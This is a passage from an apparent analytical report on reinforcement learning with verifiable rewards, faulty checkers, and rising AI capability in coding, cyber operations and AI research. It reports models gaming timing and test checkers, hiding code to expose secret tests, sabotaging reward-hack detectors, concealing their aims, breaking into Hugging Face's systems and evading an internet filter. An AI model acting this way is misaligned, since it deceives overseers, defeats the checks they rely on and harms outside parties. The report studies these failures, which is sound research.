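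A stronger model may find shortcuts that such a small one cannot. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models to solve logic puzzles by working out a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the output gave the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a model could pass by listing each train's direction without finding the rule. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, used this shortcut, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which were trained without it, did not. These models differ in many other ways, so RLVR may not explain the difference. However, *Checking the Checkers* describes a training run against the same sort of checker in which the measured score and the true score diverged after about 250 steps.

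### When a model grades itself

When there is no answer key, a developer can have the model grade its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every attempt that matched the most common answer.

On two of three training sets, the model trained on its own votes reached about the same peak accuracy on new problems as a model trained on the true answers. On the third, a collection of 17,398 competition problems, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while its score from its own votes jumped. It had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earns a perfect score because all the votes agree.

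*Checking the Checkers* reports that self-grading on large training sets ends this way even with the most stable methods, typically within about 1,000 steps. A small amount of outside checking helps a great deal. In one project, the model's majority answer could earn a reward only if it passed a Lean proof check. This method averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers. Developers can therefore manage with far fewer human-written answers, but they still need some check that the model doesn't control.

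### How reliable the checkers in use are

Checkers for mathematics mostly err by being too strict. The rule-based checkers in *Checking the Checkers* almost never accept a wrong mathematics answer, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones, and about half of correct answers to general science questions. Small choices in the setup can greatly change how many correct answers a checker accepts. Four versions of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten answers, which were all mathematically identical to the key.

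Software tests can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. The standard example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects that developers used for two years to compare coding models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems were flawed, or about 16% of the full set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for features that it did not ask for.

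For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the task description. A model can pass only by guessing the name or remembering the original fix from its pretraining data. OpenAI explains that another description covers only one of three bugs that the original programmers fixed together. The tests check all three, so models that fixed only the described bug failed. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

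OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' own histories.

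These audits mostly found false rejections, which make models look worse than they are. False passes are common too. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which a program searched for wrong repairs that still passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to use. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written repairs as they would any contribution. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to code that failed to do the job. The models couldn't revise their work after comments, as a human contributor would, so feedback might have made some of the rejected repairs acceptable. But RLVR with the same tests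 would have given the rejected repairs full reward.

### Strong models that game the score

Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, combined real progress with gaming in the same piece of work. Researchers asked the model to speed up training of a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images. The network had to reach 94% accuracy on a single chip, and the record was 1.98 seconds. In each of five runs, Fable could use 100 million tokens to write code and time it.

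The timing program measured a 22.0% improvement for Fable. After the researchers removed the changes that only affected the measurement, Fable's best solution took 1.828 seconds, a 7.6% improvement and still a record. Fable had started the training on smaller versions of the images, a known trick that nobody had published for this task. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record.

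Most of the rest came from exploiting the way the program measured time. Fable moved work into a setup stage that the program did not time. It also added a 60-second pause before the start so that the chip could cool down, and resubmitted the same solution many times in the hope of getting a faster machine. It often turned to such methods after it had reported its work complete and received an automatic message to keep improving. Fable listed "genuine" speedups separately in its notes, but the timing program could not distinguish them from the others, so people had to regrade the results.

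Gaming can make a model's abilities almost impossible to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks it hid code in its submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

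| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The first may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The last counts a stolen answer as if the model had done a day's or a week's engineering. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of competing models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

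### Whether learned cheating spreads

In November 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The team gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a signal that everything had passed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

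The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, it also got worse on every misconduct test the researchers ran, though they had not trained it for any of these behaviours. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were 65% as effective as a normal model's. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide its real aims behind a friendly answer.

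After ordinary safety training on human preferences in chat conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. Three remedies were effective: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and changing the instructions during reinforcement learning. In the third, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. A model probably learns to break rules in general when it breaks them to win a reward, but not when it has permission to cheat.

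The experiment shows that the spread can happen but does not measure how often it does. The researchers supplied knowledge of the tricks and deliberately chose weak environments. Developers normally try to remove such environments but do not find all of them. Models can also learn to cheat from one another. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which six models first learned from worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

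### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. This happened during a test, not a training run, and the evidence does not show that RLVR caused the behaviour. But a model that has earned many rewards by studying its checker may do the same in a new setting.

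OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their reinforcement learning. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused this training for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said within days that it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place,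 and by early October there was no public report that it had resumed. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses delayed training on checkable tasks at the leading developer more visibly than any shortage of text had. However, they were voluntary, and both of OpenAI's August pauses lasted only weeks.

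### What this means for dangerous skills

Faulty checkers limit how much a model can learn from RLVR. If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts and a developer wants 90% of the rewarded attempts to be correct, the checker can accept no more than about one in 9,000 wrong attempts. Tests for ordinary software often accept a much larger share. The problem probably gets worse as models improve, because harder tasks are longer and need more complicated tests, while the models get better at finding gaps in the tests.

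Developers can raise the limit by repairing their checkers, which takes labour and computing power but no new text. *Checking the Checkers* mentions an automated process that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60, and a project that reduced successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering honest success. It also notes that researchers have tested most remedies against only one type of error, usually with small models, and that nobody has yet published a training study of faulty checkers for long tasks with tools.

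The limit also varies across domains, and it may apply much less to cyber operations. If a model captures a secret flag through a weakness the designers did not intend, the attempt is a false pass by their standards, but the break-in and the skill are still real. GPT-5.6 Sol's methods of exposing hidden tests are close to this, since finding an unguarded route into a scoring program is a small exercise in finding software flaws. The main exception is a flaw specific to the exercise, such as a flag left in a readable file. Exploiting it would teach a model little about attacking a real network.

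A data wall would not reduce the dangers of reward hacking, because models learn it from environments and their checkers. It could even increase them if developers who had run out of text put more effort into RLVR on hard tasks, where false passes make up more of the reward. Penalising every trick a developer detects is risky, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would be more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, unless it could inspect the developer's systems and rule out that the model had learned to hide its misconduct.

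## Software engineering and cyber operations

Breaking into a computer system mostly involves reading code, writing code and running it to see what happens. Skill in cyber operations therefore builds on skill in software engineering, which researchers have measured for longer and in more models.

### Time horizons on software tasks

The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. A model then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and programs score the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which can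 be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $k$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If $k$ is 1 and $h$ is 16 hours, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 90% of tasks that take about 1.8 hours. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would take, and models usually finish several times faster.

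METR's estimates have grown quickly:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures date from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger one. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 on the original set, but every 89 days since 2024 in the January estimates.

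METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Mythos Preview reached this limit in May, and GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate in June depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the skills that matter for AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure.

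The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most real work lacks. METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running a test. In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam made the same point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on its own staff's work. Horizons on that work were far shorter than on METR's tasks, and between June and October, the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them.

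Naam's data are much stronger evidence against using METR's trend to forecast when AI will do whole jobs than against the claim that checkable skills are growing quickly. If training mostly improves skills that a program can check, AI's performance on tidy tasks should pull ahead of its performance on messy ones, and Naam's data show such a gap. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other domains, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth at different absolute levels. So at least until mid-2025, AI was not clearly improving faster at software than in other domains, though METR considered much of the data from those domains less reliable.

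### Software that is cheap to check

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AIs can do much longer software tasks when the results are easy to check with few resources and the work needs few new ideas. He estimated that the 50% time horizon on such tasks was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and thought that well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four. Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, so a factor of 20 would give 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. His own range for the models available on 1 March was a month to several years.

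Greenblatt based this partly on trials with software he had written to coordinate many copies of a model. He gave them two programming projects that would each take a person between 3 and 30 years. He judged that the models did 3 to 12 months of useful work on each project. One result came close to a commercial product or beat it in some respects, but it lacked features and had bugs. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its type. The code was poor in both. He spent an hour or two writing guidance at the start, and later had to restate the priorities and prompt the models to continue when they stopped too early.

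These months are one person's judgement of how much useful work the models did. They are not a time horizon in METR's sense, where an attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, because the models did not finish either project to the standard of a complete product. Greenblatt also expected horizons at 90% success to be far shorter, more like hours or days. His trials are good evidence that models can keep making progress on a large, well-specified project, but weak evidence for the exact factor of 20.

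He gives two reasons for the gap. First, companies can train models on tasks that a program can mark, and use the marks to choose between training methods. Second, a model that can run the check itself can test its work as it goes and fix its mistakes.

The second effect can be very large. Suppose a project needs 200 correct steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. Without checks, its chance of getting all 200 right is about 1 in 28,500. If it can test each step and make up to three independent attempts at it, that chance rises to about 97.5%. The model's success rate on each attempt is still 95%, and the improvement takes no extra training.

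Greenblatt thinks this second effect matters more. In his view, models perform far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks that only the developer can check during training, and only a little better on the latter than on tasks that are hard to check at all. If he is right, much of the lead in checkable software comes from how people use the models. A data wall would not remove that advantage, but it is weak evidence of how far RLVR could raise a model's ability on a fixed base model.

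The same tasks are also easy to divide up, which may explain much of the result. Members of a large team could each spend a few days on a project, picking a failing test, fixing the fault and handing over to the next person. The horizon might be days or a week instead of months if it were measured by how long each worker would need. METR excludes such work from its definition of a long task, and counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Greenblatt accepts much of this objection but argues that a model able to do week-long pieces of a divided project could still have large effects.

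One of the demonstrations Greenblatt cites is a compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. It shows both how well dividing work among copies of a model can go and where it gets stuck. A compiler translates program code into instructions that a processor can run. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one for the programming language C. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000, and the resulting 100,000 lines of code could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

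While many separate tests were failing, each copy could work on a different one. Compiling Linux was a single large job, so all 16 ran into the same fault and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the Linux files, so the copies could look for faults in different places. GCC also provided a standard to check their work against. The finished compiler was much less polished than GCC, and its programs ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisation switched off.

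If dividing tasks into pieces explains most of the success, developers may be able to train on pieces that take hours or days instead of tasks that last months, which would avoid much of the cost of long attempts. We should then also expect less progress on work that is hard to divide, such as software in which every part depends on a few early design decisions. Finding software flaws is easy to divide because many copies of a model can search different parts of a program at once, and only one needs to succeed.

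### What a cyber checker can and cannot score

Cyber exercises have good checkers when success depends on a fact about a machine. The task may be to find a planted secret or to reproduce a software fault. For a fault, a program tests whether the flawed version fails while the repaired version keeps working. In a simulated intrusion, a checker can record each stage the model completes. Some tests cover only part of an attack. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack from it, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

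Remaining unnoticed is harder to score. A program can count alarms from security software, but a real security team may investigate without raising an alarm or discover an intrusion weeks later. A test by the consultancy Booz Allen partly measures this. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the company scored models from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than the models' own claims. Claude Mythos scored 80, Grok-4.5 scored 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46. Only Mythos succeeded when it started without a stolen employee password. As the article's title indicates, the ranking depended heavily on the software around the models, so it is not a fixed order of ability.

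Active defenders also make cyber operations harder to train automatically, because they respond to what the attacker does. A developer could still train this skill automatically by having another model play the defender and restarting both from the same state. But the attacker would learn to beat the simulated defender, and its training score would not show how well it would do against people. A program also cannot calculate the value of choosing one target over another, because that depends on what the attacker wants and how the victim would respond. Tests with exact checkers therefore measure the technical part of an operation much better than the operation as a whole.

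### The UK institute's first tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published one of the longest series of cyber results. In April 2026, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quoted AISI as saying that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

AISI estimates cyber time horizons at an 80% success rate, using small, self-contained tasks such as analysing an unfamiliar program. Experts timed more than a third of the tasks, and AISI used expert estimates for the rest. Each attempt can use at most 2.5 million tokens. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

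In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, which is less than threefold growth a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

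The 4.7-month estimate was fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. The latest horizons are less reliable, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

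AISI also tested models on two simulated company networks. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and an early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete the second network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

A small gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of attempts a model completes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 3 attempts out of 10 on average, and a 98.4% chance to finish 6. With only 10 attempts, a result of 6 fits any true success rate from about 26% to 88%. Both networks were small and had no defenders. The model also started with access to them, so the tests did not measure whether it could break in.

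### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. It represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for the office, administration and research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The goal was administrative control of the research systems, and AISI planted no route to it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

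AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two models did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
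|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These results are much more consistent than those on the earlier networks. Even so, a true success rate of 78% would produce 12 successes in a row 5% of the time. The models received no help beyond the goal. AISI saw them form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier networks.

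The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no passwords. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intrusions or responding to them. The systems lacked recent security updates, and AISI had switched off one standard protection that did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on.

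The models also had no human help, which made the test harder, and AISI thinks that larger budgets or better supporting software could improve their results. It calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow down. "A floor" is a fair description of the models' technical skill on this network, but not of their ability to attack defended organisations, because the missing defenders and the setup error both made success easier.

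In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, a senior official at the NCSC, says the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own, because many have weaker security than the simulation. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, in July.

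### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck to conducting attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development too.

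OpenAI first treated a new model as High when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and described this as a precaution. About seven months later, it declared that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. The technology writer Alex Goryachev reports, from results OpenAI published with the model, that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the previous model had scored 78.5%, and found two previously undocumented flaws during OpenAI's tests.

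The seven months are not a growth rate, since neither level is a point on a measured scale, and a company can classify a model early out of caution. Outside tests give a better idea of the change. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tasks on real software and hardware without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

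| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra made large gains, but neither model solved a task at the highest level. Both models did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, so the labels do not closely match what models find difficult. Irregular's results leave some doubt about whether Astra can find and exploit flaws in the best-protected systems. Zero Energy is stronger evidence for the other route to Critical, because the models there devised their own attacks when given only a goal, though nobody was defending the network.

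### Where the cyber skill comes from

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that it had not explicitly trained the model for its cyber abilities. It attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer could produce a model with dangerous cyber abilities while training only for ordinary software work.

Software and cyber skills have improved at similar rates, which is consistent with coding practice having caused the cyber gains. AISI calculates that METR's time horizons for software tasks, measured at 80% success, have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. But the similarity does not establish the cause, because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity and larger base models would have improved both skills.

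The money and time needed for long attempts also make it unlikely that the skill came mainly from practice on whole networks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a group of 16 attempts at Zero Energy would come to about $2,700. Running as many groups as DeepSeek used for R1 would cost roughly $900 million, and only about 140 consecutive rounds would fit in 90 days. A pass-or-fail score would have given GPT-5.6 Sol no useful signal, because it never succeeded. OpenAI could have trained Astra on shorter cyber exercises or scored each stage, but at least some of the skill must have carried over from smaller tasks.

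Training on a small amount of cyber material can also add to what a model learned from general training. In 2025, Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues trained models on 486 records of successful attempts at security exercises, and the models' scores on other security benchmarks rose by up to 11.6 percentage points. These models were much weaker than Mythos and learned by imitation instead of RLVR.

Anthropic's word "explicitly" is also consistent with indirect practice. Ordinary programming tasks include security bugs, and a model that learns to find and repair one has learned much of what it needs to exploit one. Greenblatt adds that models are good at cyber operations partly because they know a lot about the field. Most of that knowledge presumably comes from pretraining on manuals, code and reports of past flaws. The skill probably has all these sources, and the public evidence does not show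 how much each contributes.

A developer that left cyber exercises out of training would therefore probably get a model that is less reliable at attacks but still unsafe. The lower reliability might protect a closely watched network, where early failures would alert defenders. It would protect much less against someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, who can try any number of times in private. Leaving out these exercises could also make the model less useful to defenders, who need to find the same flaws to repair them.

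To remove more of the skill, the developer would have to leave out much of the debugging that makes a coding model useful. Most of the protection must therefore come from controls on how people use the model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested the models with these safeguards disabled, so the Zero Energy results show what a model can do if its controls fail.

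Such controls work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to six months. Based on that estimate, Haigh expects them to match Astra's cyber skill during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

### The effect of larger base models

Software engineering and cyber operations strongly support one part of the data wall argument, because both have fast checkers, models have improved quickly at both, and the resulting skills are dangerous. But the trends cannot show that this would have happened with a fixed base model, because base models such as Moonshot AI's also grew in that period. Greenblatt expected training compute to increase substantially in 2026, mostly for pretraining, which was one of his reasons for expecting faster progress.

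Comparing versions of the same model makes it easier to tell whether a gain came from pretraining or from later training. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one did better. If they shared a base model, as versions of one model normally do, the gain came from training after pretraining. The same may be true of the 61% fall in the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and that improvement came with a new generation that may also have had a stronger base model.

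*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January estimates, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power. Cyber results through December 2026 show no slowdown. This is evidence against an early end to progress, but the reasoning behind the prediction could still be right, because better base models could have hidden a decline in the gains from reinforcement learning.

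A data wall would probably slow later gains in both skills, because stronger base models give RLVR more to build on and supply much of the knowledge that an attacker needs. But it would not undo earlier gains. Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate is that the stock of text will be exhausted in 2028, and OpenAI placed Astra at its highest cyber level in 2026. Even if every base model stopped improving in 2028, developers could still make today's cyber skills cheaper to use and more reliable, and open-weight models could reach the same level.

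## AI research: the parts with a checker and the parts without

Progress in coding also makes models more useful for AI research. Models that became good at research could delay the data wall by finding ways to learn more from each page of text. How likely this is depends partly on how much of the research a program can check.

### What a program can check

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September on how the company uses its own models, sorts AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The steps differ greatly in how hard it is to tell whether they went well:

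| Step | How to tell whether it went well | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | People judge, sometimes years later | No checker |
| Designing an experiment | Run it and see whether the result is useful | From minutes on one chip to a full training run |
| Writing the code | Compare its output with that of a slow version known to be correct | Low |
| Making the code faster | Time it and confirm that it still works | Low for small models, high for full-scale training |
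| Running it | Watch for crashes and for a training loss that stops falling | Low |
| Interpreting the result | Repeat the run to rule out chance, then judge what it means | Varies for the repeats, no checker for the meaning |

In the Redwood Research essay that estimated time horizons on easily checked software, Greenblatt thinks that little of the research at AI companies is both easy and cheap to check. The work he puts in this category includes writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a good benchmark. He is unsure about collecting data and building environments for reinforcement learning, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is sound.

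The cost of checking a result matters as much as whether it can be checked. METR expects improvements to post-training and to how finished models are run to be cheap to verify. But a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on a training run to learn how good a new pretraining method really is. Developers therefore try such methods on small models first, which is cheaper but an imperfect test.

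### Making training code faster

Anthropic has tested its own models on one of the checkable steps. The model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make that code run faster. Anthropic reports a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026, so the speedup doubled roughly every 2.7 months.

These are the company's own figures, and the size of the speedup depends on how slow the original code was. Engineers have already optimised the code for real training runs, so a 52-fold gain is unlikely there. The test is also small. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic's internal evaluation of automated research runs on ordinary processors instead of the specialised chips that developers use for large models.

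In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that takes earlier optimisation into account. It compares what an agent and a human expert can achieve with the same budget, including the cost of experiments. Agents tend to make faster progress at first and then run out of ideas, so people eventually overtake them. METR calls the budget at which this happens the agent's expenditure horizon.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. Two frequent contributors said a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then started six agent runs from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026.

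After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. At METR's human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of only 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up in a repeat test, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains. METR admits that its agents probably ran experiments inefficiently, but it doubts that a more efficient setup would have raised the largest speedup much. It tested agents only on their own, so the results do not measure how much agents would help a human expert.

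Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts by 18 models at a related contest and got more impressive results. The aim was to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. The agents started at 3,290 steps, had no internet access, and knew only that a better method existed. The best human entry claimed 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the best human entry. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

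The different starting points probably explain much of the contrast. METR's agents had to improve on the work of dozens of contestants, while Prime Intellect's started well behind the human record and could catch up by rediscovering known techniques. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. Fable had presumably learned about many of these in pretraining. Prime Intellect also kept only each model's best run, usually out of three or more, so the scores are weak evidence of reliability.

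The contest had an exact checker, but the models' results still depended on their judgement. Almost all of them thought of the same useful ideas. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice rejected a good technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retested failed ideas after the rest of the method changed. When Fable ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

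### What developers report about their own research

Contests leave out most of a researcher's working day. OpenAI has tried to measure it by estimating how often its coding agents complete the tasks that its staff give them. An update from November 2026, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives these success rates without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
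|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI measured its own products here, and outsiders cannot check the data. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. In the September report, OpenAI said it used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded uncertain cases. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention.

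Success also varied with the kind of work. The table below combines figures from the November update with others quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
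| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
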